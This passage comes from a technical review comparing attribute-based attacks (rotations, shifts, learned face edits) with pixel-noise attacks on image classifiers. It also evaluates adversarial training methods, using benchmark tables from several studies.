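Engstrom and colleagues tried the same combination with a more thorough search over the attribute. For a range of values of ε, they combined PGD with a random rotation and shift, and then with their grid of transformations. The losses in accuracy roughly added up, whereas two attacks that exploited the same weakness would mostly break the same pictures, making the joint loss close to the larger of the two separate losses. They therefore conclude that robustness to one kind of change is largely independent of robustness to the other. They also found that an MNIST network trained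 to withstand pixel noise kept 1.20% accuracy under the grid search, compared with 26.02% for the ordinary network.

The FashionMNIST results allow a rough check. The table shows how many points of accuracy four classifiers lost under each attack. The classifiers differ in the altered pictures used to train them.

| Trained on | Rotation alone | Noise alone | Sum | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
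| Ordinary pictures | 18.86 | 86.00 | 104.86 | 92.44 |
| Attribute changes | 6.12 | 78.55 | 84.67 | 89.64 |
| Pixel noise | 16.97 | 40.51 | 57.48 | 41.49 |
| Both | 4.02 | 8.23 | 12.25 | 12.55 |

The rule can't be tested on the ordinary classifier, because the sum is larger than the 93.37 points of accuracy it could lose. For the classifier trained on both kinds of change, the sum is almost exactly right. The classifier trained on pixel noise seems to break the rule, since adding rotation lowered its accuracy by only one more point. But the joint attack left this classifier at 50.92%, while PGD alone reduced it to 36.42%, so the joint figure is far from the worst case.

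The joint loss can also exceed the sum of the separate losses, as it does for the classifier trained on attribute changes. Suppose the correct label's score exceeds the next-highest score by 1.0, the worst rotation lowers this margin by 0.4 and noise lowers it by 0.7. The classifier still labels the picture correctly under either attack alone but not under both, so the picture counts only towards the joint loss.

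### Three directions out of 3,072

A calculation for a linear classifier, the simplest kind, shows why an attack that can change only a few attributes should be weak. The classifier multiplies each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by a weight and adds the products to get a score, whose sign determines the class. The length of a change to the image is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to those values. A change of length r moves the score most when it points along the weight vector w, and it then moves the score by r · ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w.

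Now suppose that the attacker can move only in three random directions, u₁, u₂ and u₃, which are perpendicular to one another and have length 1. The best step of length r moves the score by

r · √( (w·u₁)² + (w·u₂)² + (w·u₃)² ).

Over a full set of 3,072 perpendicular directions, these squares add up to ‖w‖². Three of them therefore add up to 3/3,072 of ‖w‖² on average, and the square root of that fraction is 1/32. For a step of the same length, the restricted attacker moves the score only about 1/32 as far, so it needs a step about 32 times as long to change the label.

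Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a general version of this result. If an attacker can use only m random directions out of d, the shortest change that alters the label is about √(d/m) times as long as the shortest unrestricted change. The result extends to neural networks if the boundary between the two classes is flat enough near the picture. They tested the formula on 1,000 pictures for each of four networks. When the attacker can use one hundredth of the directions, the formula gives a factor of 10, and the measured factor was 4% to 10% larger on average.

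Three directions out of 3,072 is a much smaller share than they tested, and with so few directions the factor depends heavily on chance. For a two-class linear classifier, their theorem guarantees only that the factor lies between about 14 and 143 with 90% probability.

The penalty is larger if the limit applies to each pixel separately, as it does in the pixel ball. An attacker who controls every pixel value can move the linear score by ε times the sum of the absolute values of all 3,072 weights. One who controls three pixel values gets only three terms of that sum, or about 1/1,024 of the total. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, confirmed this scaling on networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They confined PGD to a new random set of pixel values for each picture and measured how often it succeeded at each ε.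 Curves for different numbers of pixel values lined up when they multiplied ε by the share of values the attacker controlled, or by the square root of that share when they limited the total length of the change instead. An attacker with at least a tenth of the values was nearly as successful as one with all of them, but success dropped sharply below that.

Godfrey and colleagues point out that most attacks of this kind choose their directions carefully, and that some directions are likely to work better than random ones. Attribute directions are an example.

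### Longer steps in better directions

Attribute changes can move a picture in only a few directions, but they make up for this with much longer steps. Pixel noise with ε = 8/255 moves a CIFAR-10 picture by a length of at most 8/255 × √3,072 = 1.74. To change a linear score as much as a step of that length in the best direction, an attacker limited to three random directions would need a step of about 56, roughly the distance between an all-black picture and an all-white one.

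No rotation moves a picture that far, but a rotation can still move it much further than noise can. Suppose a rotation changes the pixel values by a root mean square of 0.2. The change then has length 0.2 × √3,072 = 11.1, more than six times that of the noise. This makes up for some of the factor of 32, so the attacker with three numbers moves the score about a fifth as far as the pixel attacker.

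Engstrom and colleagues' exhaustive search over an angle and two shifts left a CIFAR-10 network with almost no accuracy. An attacker with only a fifth of the effect should do much less damage, so rotation and shifting must do far more harm than random directions of the same length. They change a picture mostly along its edges, and *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* found that the warps that fool networks also concentrate there. A large rotation also moves the picture along a curve in pixel space. The pixels change in a different direction at each angle, so the attacker reaches more of the space than three fixed directions would allow.

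Fawzi and colleagues restricted an attack to carefully chosen directions. The attacker could add only blends of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various sizes and positions, which gave about one direction for every 228 pixel values. The resulting change was too faint to see, but it made a network label the picture "pineapple".

### What more attributes add

Joshi and colleagues tested the effect of the number of attributes, k, in a small artificial experiment in which they could set k exactly. They made 500 noisy copies of ten digits, each shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels, and trained a two-layer network to separate 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. It reached 99.6% accuracy on test pictures. The attacker could then change the pictures in one of two ways:

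- The additive attack adds a combination of k fixed patterns to the picture.
- The multiplicative attack measures how much of each of the k patterns the picture contains, multiplies each amount by a number that the attacker chooses, and rebuilds the picture from the results.

Joshi and colleagues also tried versions of the additive and multiplicative attacks that set negative pixel values to zero. Accuracy fell as k grew in every case. The additive attack was stronger than the multiplicative one at every k, and setting negative values to zero weakened both. To their surprise, they conclude that more nonlinear transformations make weaker attacks.

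Their finding about k fits the calculation above, but their conclusion about nonlinearity is doubtful, because for a given picture the multiplicative attack is also linear in the numbers the attacker sets. The main difference from the additive attack is that it discards everything in the picture except the k patterns, and no attribute edit does that.

They also proved a limit on the damage for a linear classifier and two classes of pictures, each scattered evenly around its own average. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the share of pictures that an additive attack can make the classifier get wrong is at most

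exp( −(M − k · a · ε)² / (2σ²) ).

M is how far the average picture lies on the correct side of the boundary, σ measures the scatter, and a depends on how closely the patterns line up with the classifier's weights. The theorem applies only if M is at least k · a · ε, where k is the number of attributes. If M is 4, σ is 1 and a · ε is 0.5, the limit is 0.2% for one attribute, 4.4% for three and 61% for six, and the theorem no longer applies beyond eight.

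This is an upper limit on the damage, so it shows that an attacker with few attributes can't do much harm under these conditions, but not that the harm grows as fast as the limit does. It also doesn't cover real attribute attacks, which work by changing some pixels by more than ε. The proof assumes that no pixel changes by more than ε, so all the attacker's images lie inside the pixel ball and the attack can never be stronger than a pixel attack that can use the whole ball. The proof also doesn't apply to neural networks, whose decision boundaries can be curved.

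In an experiment closer to practice, Gao and colleagues ran the joint attack with one, two or three geometric attributes on a tissue-image classifier trained on PGD noise.

| Attributes the attacker can change | Accuracy, searched | Accuracy, random values |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | 57.41% | 62.77% |
| Rotation | 37.32% | 38.30% |
| Reshaping | 30.30% | 41.36% |
| Scaling and rotation | 35.80% | 37.32% |
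| Scaling and reshaping | 29.44% | 35.41% |
| Rotation and reshaping | 26.29% | 38.42% |
| All three | 22.07% | 33.17% |

Each added attribute made the searched attack stronger, but which attributes it used mattered more than how many. Reshaping alone was a stronger attack than scaling and rotation combined.

### Training pictures and natural-looking edits

The gap may also reflect the classifiers' training data. An ordinary training set includes faces with many kinds of smile but no pictures with optimised noise. Gao and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Changing the smile lowered their gender classifier's accuracy by 7 points, and rotation lowered the tissue classifier's by 9, perhaps because tissue has no upright position under a microscope. Rotation lowered the clothing classifier's accuracy by 18 points, and shop photographs of clothes are nearly all upright. The comparison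 is loose, since the pictures, attributes and editors all differ.

Engstrom and colleagues offer a cleaner test, because they trained the same network with and without random crops. Training without crops lowered an ImageNet network's accuracy from 60.42% to 45.17% under the worst shift, and from 31.42% to 16.52% under the worst combination of rotation and shift. Accuracy on unaltered photographs also fell by 5 points, so not all of the drop is a loss of robustness.

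Adding pixel noise to the training set narrows the gap by making pixel attacks less effective. The ordinary clothing classifier was 69 points more accurate after the attribute search than after the strongest pixel attack. For a classifier trained on PGD noise, the difference was only 11 points (76.42% versus 65.31%). Much of the gap therefore depends on the training data. The number of directions still matters, because it is one reason ordinary training can cover smiles but not every possible pattern of noise.

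Attribute attacks may also be weaker because the edited pictures look natural and stay close to the training data. Earlier studies that Godfrey and colleagues review found that pixel attacks tend to move pictures off the surface on which real pictures lie, and that classifiers are more vulnerable when more directions lead off it. Joshi and colleagues likewise suggest that keeping the picture natural hampers the attacker, and ask whether naturalness might itself be a defence.

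Their own evidence is mixed. The classifier still got some edited portraits right despite severe artefacts, so moving away from the training data does not by itself cause errors. An attack using an editor trained on three face attributes reduced the classifier's accuracy to almost zero, so natural-looking edits can also cause errors. It is also hard to separate "close to the training data" from "covered by training". A photograph rotated by 30 degrees looks natural to a person but is unlike almost everything in the training set.

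The requirement that an edit keep the correct label also limits the attacker, but it can't explain much of the gap in these experiments. A shoe is still a shoe upside down, so the 45-degree limit on FashionMNIST was the experimenters' choice, and allowing any rotation could only have increased the damage. Pixel attacks are also limited by the need to keep the correct label, since large enough noise hides the object.

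### How much of the gap is weak search

Gao and colleagues searched for the worst angle with ten gradient steps. On CIFAR-10, gradient search missed most of the errors that Engstrom and colleagues' grid found. The 74.51% that Gao and colleagues report for rotated clothes is therefore only an upper bound on the worst-case accuracy, which may be much lower. They note that accuracy under the joint attack stops falling after about 30 steps, but this does not show that the search found the worst case, because a gradient search stuck at a local maximum of the loss also stops improving.

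Two of their results confirm that the attribute search misses the worst allowed changes. A tissue classifier trained on attribute changes had 76.24% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 87.91% after the attribute attack, and a gender classifier trained the same way rose from 94.00% to 94.20%. The attack is allowed to leave a picture unaltered, so accuracy under the worst allowed changes can't exceed accuracy on unaltered pictures. The attack must have replaced some pictures that the classifier got wrong with versions that it got right.

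When an attack changes a single attribute, such as a smile slider or an angle, sweeping its full range takes little compute and keeps the search from missing the worst case. Pixel attacks are much less likely to miss it. On FashionMNIST, PGD, the noise network and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which minimises the margin between the correct label and its rivals, left accuracies of 6.17%, 7.37% and 6.48%. Because three different searches ended this close together, they are probably near the true worst case.

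### Attribute attacks that do as much damage

Engstrom and colleagues' exhaustive search reduced a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 2.80%. Joshi and colleagues' attacks with a single Fader Network trained on three face attributes reduced accuracy to between 1% and 3%. Each attack set only three numbers, so an attack can be strong with only a few entries in α, even if some of the face edits overlap with gender.

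Attacks that can change more numbers are stronger still. Wong and Kolter used PGD to search the code z of their CIFAR-10 corruption editor for the worst-case image. They tried three limits on the length of z, chosen to include a quarter, half and three quarters of the codes of real corruptions.

| CIFAR-10 classifier | Unaltered | Real corruptions | Worst, small limit | Worst, middle limit | Worst, large limit |
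|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 67.0% | 20.1% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Trained on pixel noise | 89.7% | 71.2% | 60.2% | 50.7% | 23.6% |

Even the smallest set made the ordinary classifier misclassify most pictures. The real corruptions are fixed in advance, so the drop from 67.0% to 20.1% shows how much more harmful a search makes changes that a classifier would usually classify correctly if they were chosen at random.

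Training on pixel noise helped much more in the worst case than on the real corruptions, where it gained only 4 points. This suggests that part of what the search found was a fine pattern resembling pixel noise rather than plausible fog. The classifier trained on noise also had extra training images, which may account for some of its advantage.

*Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* describes a clearer exception, an attack that displaces each pixel separately. The attack made two CIFAR-10 networks give a chosen wrong label for 99.56% and 98.84% of pictures. In a separate test, 93 people saw warped ImageNet photographs beside the originals, each pair for two seconds, and chose the more realistic one. They chose the warped photograph 47.01% of the time, where 50% would mean they could not tell the two apart.

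The warps also got past defences designed for noise. On a CIFAR-10 network trained against PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on 21.4% of pictures and the warp on 49.19%. For an MNIST network, the figures were 2.96% and 48.38%. The comparison somewhat favours the warp, because the Carlini-Wagner attack had to stay within the noise limit used in training, while the warp faced only a penalty for uneven movement.

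This attack can adjust two numbers for every pixel, so its success supports the argument from degrees of freedom more than it contradicts it. Neither its success nor that of Instruct2Attack, which can adjust 8,192 numbers, is evidence that rotation or another named attribute is as dangerous as noise.

### A pixel baseline that can't be right

Joshi and colleagues compared their attack on a gender classifier with several pixel attacks and with a grid search over rotations and other affine transformations. They report a result that would reverse the usual ranking, in which pixel attacks are stronger than attribute attacks.

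| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| One step along the gradient (FGSM) | 91.6% |
| Grid search over affine transformations | 41.0% |
| PGD | 26.2% |
| Best single attribute | 14.01% |
| Best three attributes | 1.00% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.00% |

They conclude that attribute attacks outperform PGD. To make the comparison fair, they gave the pixel attacks an ε of 1.74, the largest change that any of their multi-attribute edits made to a pixel value. But their pixel values run from −1 to 1, so 1.74 is 87% of the whole range. With that limit, the attacker can give any pixel any value between −0.74 and 0.74, whatever its original value, and could therefore replace a portrait with a slightly faded photograph of someone else.

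*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends running attacks with no limit on the size of the change as a check. An unlimited attack should always succeed, because it can turn the picture into a real example of another class, so one that fails is being used incorrectly. An ε of 1.74 is almost no limit, so PGD should have reduced accuracy to nearly 0%, as the Carlini-Wagner attack did.

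The table shows that PGD missed errors it could have found. Joshi and colleagues chose ε so that the pictures from their attacks on several attributes would fall within the limit, so PGD was allowed to produce every one of them. The three-attribute attack left 1.00% accuracy, so for about a quarter of the pictures, PGD missed an error that existed within the limit.

Step size is one possible cause. Godfrey and colleagues found that with some standard step sizes PGD never reached the edge of its allowed set, so the attack was weaker than its ε suggested. For example, 40 steps of 0.01 can move a pixel by at most 0.4, far short of an ε of 1.74. Step size alone may not explain the result, because in Gao and colleagues' experiment a much smaller ε was enough to reduce another gender classifier's accuracy on the same dataset to 10.35%.

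The loss may also have been nearly flat where the classifier was very confident, which would leave PGD with little gradient to follow. The Carlini-Wagner attack avoids this by using the classifier's raw scores. FGSM's single step of 1.74 pushes almost every pixel to black or white, far beyond the small neighbourhood where the gradient is a useful guide.

### What "milder" means for changes of equal size

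Comparing the strength of attribute and pixel attacks requires a common measure of how large a change is. If both are limited to the same pixel distance from the original image, the strongest attribute attack can't be stronger than the strongest pixel attack, because the pixel attack can produce every image the attribute attack can. But pixel distance is a poor measure of how much a person notices, as the example of a pen stroke shifted by one pixel showed.

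Some researchers measure the size of a change by how much it lowers a classifier's accuracy. Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders (2020), in *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness*, adjusted pixel noise and six natural changes, including blur, a wave distortion and a ring that covers part of the image, until each lowered a ResNet-152's accuracy by 10 points. They did this on five image datasets.

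*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) sets a range of sizes for each attack. The range starts at the largest size that barely affects a network trained to withstand that attack. It ends where the network's accuracy falls below 25% or people become confused. Within this range, the paper chooses six sizes so that the accuracies match those under a standard pixel attack as closely as possible.

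These methods are useful for comparing defences, but they can't show which kind of change is more dangerous, because they set both kinds to do equal damage from the start. Gulshad and colleagues also drew their natural changes at random but optimised the pixel noise, so they compared an average case with a worst case.

The ranking can reverse when changes are random instead of chosen by an attacker. Random pixel noise is close to harmless. By the formula of Fawzi and colleagues, a change to a CIFAR-10 picture in a random direction must be about √3,072 ≈ 55 times as large as one in the best direction to change the label. A random rotation and shift, however, lowered the accuracy of Engstrom and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network by more than 30 points. Attribute changes are therefore the greater danger for a camera that nobody is trying to fool.

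When an attacker can search for the most damaging change, how attribute and pixel attacks compare depends on the limit placed on each. The most relevant limit is the largest change of each kind after which people still give the picture its original label. Noise well within that limit leaves an ordinary classifier with almost no accuracy. A smile slider may never do so, however thorough the search. Rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels nearly do on CIFAR-10, but rotations and shifts left a ResNet-50 with 31% accuracy on ImageNet. Of these attacks, only the slider is clearly weaker because of the attribute itself, and the one published figure for it, 88.30%, comes from a gradient search that nobody has checked against a full sweep of the slider.

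## Training classifiers to withstand attribute changes

Ordinary classifiers fail on rotated photographs partly because nearly all their training photographs were upright. Adding randomly changed pictures to the training set addresses this gap, but on large photographs it does little against an attacker who searches thoroughly for a change that causes an error. Training on the most damaging versions helps much more, though the protection seldom extends to kinds of change left out of training.

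### Random changes and the worst of ten

Adversarial training looks for the network weights that minimise

the average, over the training pictures, of max L(f(x′), y) over all x′ in S(x).

A few steps of PGD approximate the maximum loss well for pixel noise, but PGD gets stuck on rotations and shifts. Running the 775-point grid on every training picture would make training hundreds of times slower. Engstrom and colleagues instead used their worst-of-10 search and, at each step, trained on the transformation with the highest loss. This requires ten forward passes and one backward pass instead of one of each, so training takes about six times as long.

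They also tried a majority vote, which needs no new training. The network classifies several copies of the input image, each randomly rotated by up to 15 degrees and shifted by up to 5%, and returns the most common label. In the table, "grid" means accuracy after the 775-point search.

| Training | MNIST, grid | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, grid | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
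| Ordinary | 26.02% | 92.62% | 2.80% | 75.96% | 31.42% |
| Ordinary, with vote | 18.80% | 80.37% | 7.85% | 73.19% | 40.21% |
| Random transformations | 95.79% | 90.02% | 58.90% | 65.96% | 32.90% |
| Worst-of-10 | 97.32% | 91.34% | 69.17% | 76.14% | 52.76% |
| Worst-of-10, with vote | 96.95% | 93.38% | 77.33% | 74.92% | 56.45% |

Training on random transformations almost solves the problem on MNIST but adds only 1.5 points on ImageNet. The ImageNet network also lost ten points of accuracy on unaltered photographs and, oddly, did better on randomly transformed ones (68.60%). Worst-of-10 training draws from the same transformations and lost no accuracy on unaltered photographs, so the transformations alone can't explain the drop. Something else in the training probably went wrong, and the network's 32.90% accuracy under attack may understate what plain augmentation can do.

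After worst-of-10 training, ImageNet accuracy is still 23 points lower under the grid search than on unaltered photographs. Ten random draws often miss a weakness that appears in only a small share of the allowed transformations, so many training steps overlook errors that the grid search would find.

The vote helps because the angles that fool the network are scattered, so when the network misclassifies a photograph at one angle, it will usually still classify most of the rotated copies correctly. When the network fails over a wide range of angles, as the ordinary MNIST network probably does, it misclassifies the copies together and the vote makes things worse.

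### Penalising a change of prediction

Worst-of-10 training asks only for the right label on the transformed picture. Yang and colleagues also ask the network to give the picture and its transformed version the same probabilities. Their training loss is

L(f(x′), y) + λ · KL( f(x′), f(x) ),

where x′ is the transformed picture, λ sets the weight of the penalty, and the KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Suppose the network gives the correct one of two labels a probability of 0.9 on the upright picture and 0.6 on the rotated one. The penalty is 0.6 · log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 · log(0.4/0.1) = 0.31. If both probabilities were 0.6, the ordinary loss on the rotated picture would be the same but the penalty would be zero.

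Tests of the penalty used CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, with rotations up to 30 degrees and shifts up to 3 pixels. The last two rows of the table are for a network with a different architecture, designed to treat quarter-turns of an image alike.

| Training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, grid | SVHN, unaltered | SVHN, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.11% | 9.52% | 95.48% | 18.85% |
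| Random transformations | 89.93% | 58.29% | 93.97% | 82.60% |
| Random transformations and penalty | 89.47% | 73.22% | 96.23% | 90.92% |
| Worst-of-10 | 91.76% | 71.17% | 96.03% | 90.35% |
| Worst-of-10 and penalty | 90.41% | 77.47% | 96.13% | 92.71% |
| Quarter-turn network, ordinary | 93.39% | 16.85% | 96.07% | 25.12% |
| Quarter-turn network, random rotations | 93.08% | 71.64% | 95.05% | 84.90% |

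The third row is the most useful in practice because one random transformation with the penalty did slightly better against the grid than worst-of-10 without it, using a fraction of the computation. Yang and colleagues chose the λ that gave the best worst-case accuracy on the test images, which slightly inflates the results in the penalised rows, but the gains held over a wide range of λ.

They also prove that, under certain conditions, robustness to such transformations doesn't reduce ordinary accuracy. They assume that the sets of rotated versions of different pictures don't overlap, and that the correct label is the same throughout each set. The best possible classifier can then give one answer per set without losing accuracy. Pixel balls, the sets of images within a small pixel distance of each picture, do overlap. If pictures filled the space between a cat and a dog, a chain of overlapping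 balls would join them, and a classifier that never changed its answer inside any ball would have to give the cat and the dog the same label.

The proof assumes unlimited data and a network that can represent any invariant function. On real data, the penalty raised accuracy on unaltered images of house numbers but lowered it by about two points on CIFAR-10. House numbers are often tilted in the original photographs, so a network that is insensitive to tilt also has an advantage on the ordinary test set.

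### Building the invariance into the network

The quarter-turn network applies every filter in four orientations and their mirror images. A quarter-turn of the picture only rearranges the eight responses, and pooling over them removes the difference. With ordinary training, this network kept 16.85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the grid search, because its guarantee covers turns of 90, 180 and 270 degrees and the attacker used turns of up to 30 degrees. With random rotations in training, it beat the standard network trained the same way by 13 points and roughly matched the standard network trained with the penalty. Two other designs, which estimate the picture's transformation and then undo it, kept only 13.15% and 36.68% accuracy on house numbers until their training included rotations.

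Anti-aliased networks blur each feature map before subsampling it. This addresses shifts but not rotations, and it can't guarantee that a deep network will be invariant even to shifts.

In a 2026 method, Jiao and colleagues train a network to rely on the same parts of an object before and after a transformation. A search adds image regions one at a time until they support the prediction strongly enough on their own. Training then pushes the network to rank the corresponding regions first in the flipped or rotated picture. On ImageNet, this raised average accuracy on transformed pictures by 0.55 percentage points for a ResNet-50 and 0.33 for a ConvNeXt-B, and lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by at most 0.30 points. These average-case gains are tiny, so making the evidence more consistent does not seem to improve accuracy much.

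### Attribute-guided training, line by line

When a learned editor makes the changes, the trainer has a new problem, since the most damaging picture may be one that the editor has spoiled. The attribute-guided training of Gokhale and colleagues illustrates this well. Its stated goal is the usual one, with the maximum taken over attribute vectors within a distance ε of the original:

minimise over the weights the sum, over the training pictures, of max L over all α′ with |α′ − α| ≤ ε.

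The published algorithm does something else:

1. Train the classifier on the original pictures for a few epochs.
2. Every few epochs, take a sample of training pictures. For each one, record the classifier's internal features z and its prediction.
3. Choose a starting attribute vector α′ and let the editor produce the changed picture.
4. Run the classifier on the changed picture to get its features z′ and a new prediction.
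5. Move α′ a small step in the direction that lowers L_cls − β · ( λ₁‖z − z′‖² + λ₂‖α − α′‖² ). Repeat steps 4 and 5 ten or fifteen times, editing the picture afresh each time.
6. Add the final picture to the training set with its original label, and continue ordinary training on the larger set.

The classification loss L_cls is low when the prediction on the changed picture agrees with the correct label and with the classifier's prediction on the original. Step 5 therefore lowers this loss, although the stated goal calls for raising it. The search maximises the distance from the original, in features and in attributes. It looks for unusual pictures that the classifier still gets right, unlike adversarial training, which looks for pictures that the classifier gets wrong.

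Choosing low-loss edits is sensible when the editor is unreliable. In the paper's colour experiment, the editor sometimes drew a second object in another colour, and a search for high loss would have selected those pictures and taught the classifier wrong labels. But the low-loss rule also discards valid pictures with high loss, which are the most useful for training. Exact rotations rarely make a label wrong, so with them the rule mostly discards useful pictures. None of the paper's comparisons includes a version that maximises the loss, so they don't show which effect is larger.

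The algorithm also never returns α′ to the range set by ε, so only the step size and the number of steps limit the change. On MNIST the step size is 0.1, β is 5 and λ₂ is 1. The attribute term alone then doubles the distance between α′ and α at every step, a 1,024-fold increase in ten steps unless the classification loss counteracts it. In the colour experiment the step size is 0.00005, and the same term increases the distance by only about 0.02 per cent in fifteen steps. The result there may depend mostly on the starting vector, which the algorithm does not specify. However, raising β visibly changed the pictures, so the feature term must have some effect.

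### What attribute-guided training achieved

Gokhale and colleagues built the CLEVR-Singles test set for a task in which classifiers tell eight colours apart. When the test images combined sizes and positions in new ways, ordinary training reached 89.92% accuracy and attribute-guided training reached 95.22%. In the harder "material and position" test, ordinary training reached 59.90%, the better of two methods that alter pixels reached 65.50%, and attribute-guided training reached 69.49%.

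The name of the harder test is misleading, because only the position of the objects is new. The training pictures contain both metal and rubber objects in both northern quarters of the scene, and the test pictures contain both materials in the two southern quarters. The editor was trained on the same pictures, so it had no examples of objects in the south either. Shifting the training pictures at random would probably have addressed this weakness more directly, but the baselines did not include that.

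On MNIST, an exact warp replaced a learned editor, and the test digits were randomly rotated by up to 45 degrees, shifted by up to 10 pixels and scaled by a factor between 0.7 and 1.3.

| Training | Rotation | Shift | Scaling | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.44% | 27.67% | 95.76% | 21.91% |
| On samples from Wong and Kolter's learned set | 87.86% | 45.36% | 96.00% | 39.38% |
| Attribute-guided | 84.93% | 52.95% | 96.11% | 41.43% |

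Nearly all the gain comes from shifts. Adding generated pictures equal to 70% of the training set, instead of 30%, raised the last figure to about 51%. These are average-case results, so a search for the worst transformation would give lower figures.

The method can also use a crude substitute for changes that nobody has modelled. With only two attributes, the strength of blur and of random noise, it raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with fog, snow and other corruptions from 66.4% to 72.3%.

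### Training on a learned set

Wong and Kolter maximise the loss over the images that their editor can produce from a code z of limited length. At each training step they run PGD on z, project it back within the limit whenever it grows too long, and train on the resulting image. The table compares this with other ways of training on the same 12 CIFAR-10 corruptions. The last column uses the largest of their three limits on z.

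| Training | Unaltered | Real corruptions | Corruption types absent from training | Worst case in the learned set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 10.1% |
| Real corrupted pictures | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 17.8% |
| Random samples from the editor | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 43.4% |
| Worst samples from the editor | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 55.6% |

Most of the improvement over ordinary training comes from the random samples, and the search adds another 12 points. The same is true for rotations on CIFAR-10, where random transformations add 56 points and worst-of-10 adds another 10.

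The same editor made the training pictures and the attack, so the 55.6% figure could partly reflect the classifier learning patterns specific to the editor's output. The results on real corruptions are an independent check, and they are reassuring. Training on the editor's output beat training on real corrupted pictures, perhaps because the editor can produce endless intermediate versions of 12 fixed corruptions.

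The result was less clear for lighting, where the network had to label the material of each part of a scene. Under the worst lighting in the learned set, accuracy was 35.4% after training on the worst samples and 27.1% after training on real photographs under many lights. On real lighting, training on the real photographs did better, with 45.2% accuracy compared with 41.7% for the worst samples.

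Wong and Kolter's method needs matched pictures from before and after the change. Robey and colleagues avoid this requirement with what they call models of natural variation. They use a generative network that translates images from one collection into the style of another and can learn from unmatched collections. They then train the classifier on the translated pictures. In a thesis, Robey also reuses models learned on one dataset to train classifiers on others, so a model of a change does not have to be learned again for each task.

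In *Adversarial Training with Natural Transformation*, Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2021) use statistical analysis to find directions in a face or animal generator that change lighting, pose or expression, then train a classifier on small worst-case moves along them. They describe a gain of about 8% over training on pixel noise, but their tables show gains of 0.4 to 2.3 points. These gains appear to be in accuracy on unedited test pictures, so they reveal little about resistance to edits. Adding random noise to the generator's code did nearly as well on most tasks and better on predicting age.

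### Face recognition in 2026

Face recognition systems compare lists of features to decide whether two photographs show the same person. *StyleAT* (Shapira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence for these systems. Its attack finds the code from which a face generator reproduces a photograph, then changes the code in gradient steps to make the generated face's features less similar to those of another photograph of the same person. The length of the change is at most β. The full attack uses 30 steps and takes about 8 seconds per picture, roughly a tenth of the time an earlier diffusion attack needs. A three-step version is fast enough for training.

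The training loss has three parts, which use the original photograph, the edited photograph, and the edited photograph with added pixel noise. Each part pushes its image's features closer to those of the same person than to those of the most similar other person in the batch. The table shows the share of same-person pairs from the Labeled Faces in the Wild collection that a ResNet still accepted after the full attack. The last column shows the share that people judged to be the same person, in a study with 181 participants and photographs from two collections.

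| Limit on the edit | Undefended | Defended | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 99.1% | 99.5% | about 85% |
| β = 1 | 93.5% | 97.7% | 64.8% |
| β = 2 | 70.8% | 84.3% | 48.2% |
| β = 3 | 39.5% | 50.7% | 33.2% |

The defence also helped against the diffusion attack, which was not used in training, raising acceptance from 33.8% to 47.2% at the strongest setting. On a second set of faces, the gain at β = 3 was less than one percentage point.

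The last column of the table undermines the results for large edits. At β = 3, people thought that two thirds of the pairs showed different people, so a system that rejects such a pair is arguably right. Training on edits of that size therefore taught the system to accept faces that most people would not match. A system trained this way might also be easier to fool with an edited photograph of a stranger, but Shapira and colleagues measured only wrongful rejections under attack.

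### Does robustness carry over?

Accuracy can drop when an attack differs even slightly from the transformations used in training. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, Engstrom and colleagues trained a network on random rotations and shifts with the empty corners filled in black. Its accuracy under a grid search was 59.87% with black corners but only 40.55% with corners filled by a mirror image. Training with both fillings gave 56.95% and 52.60%, respectively.

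Training on pixel noise does not protect a classifier against rotations and shifts. On MNIST, the noise-trained network was far less accurate under the grid search than an ordinarily trained one, and the gap came from shifts. Under the worst shift alone, accuracy was 34.13% for the noise-trained network and 89.80% for the ordinary one, while the two were about equal under the worst rotation alone. On CIFAR-10, the noise-trained network did slightly better under the combined search (6.02% against 2.80%) but worse under rotations or shifts alone.

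Gao and colleagues tested carry-over in both directions, with the attribute attack of Joshi and colleagues and with PGD.

| Pictures | Attribute attack, ordinary training | Attribute attack, trained on PGD noise | PGD, ordinary training | PGD, trained on attribute changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 82.36% | 84.06% | 9.83% | 12.40% |
| FashionMNIST | 74.96% | 76.42% | 6.17% | 7.94% |
| CelebA | 88.30% | 90.68% | 10.35% | 35.77% |
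| Prostate tissue | 80.70% | 78.90% | 1.42% | 8.41% |

Noise training raised or lowered accuracy under the attribute attack by only about two points. Attribute training left the classifiers vulnerable to noise, which contradicts a remark by Gokhale and colleagues, reported without a test, that their kind of training also protects against tiny pixel changes. The portraits are a partial exception. The smile is the only attribute in the table produced by a learned editor, so the training pictures may have contained faint patterns that helped train the classifier to resist noise.

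Results for face recognition are similar. Adding the pixel-noise component to Shapira and colleagues' training raised or lowered accuracy under their own attack by about one point. It raised accuracy by up to 9.3 points under the diffusion attack, which leaves fine pixel patterns as well as visible edits.

### Training against both, and what it costs

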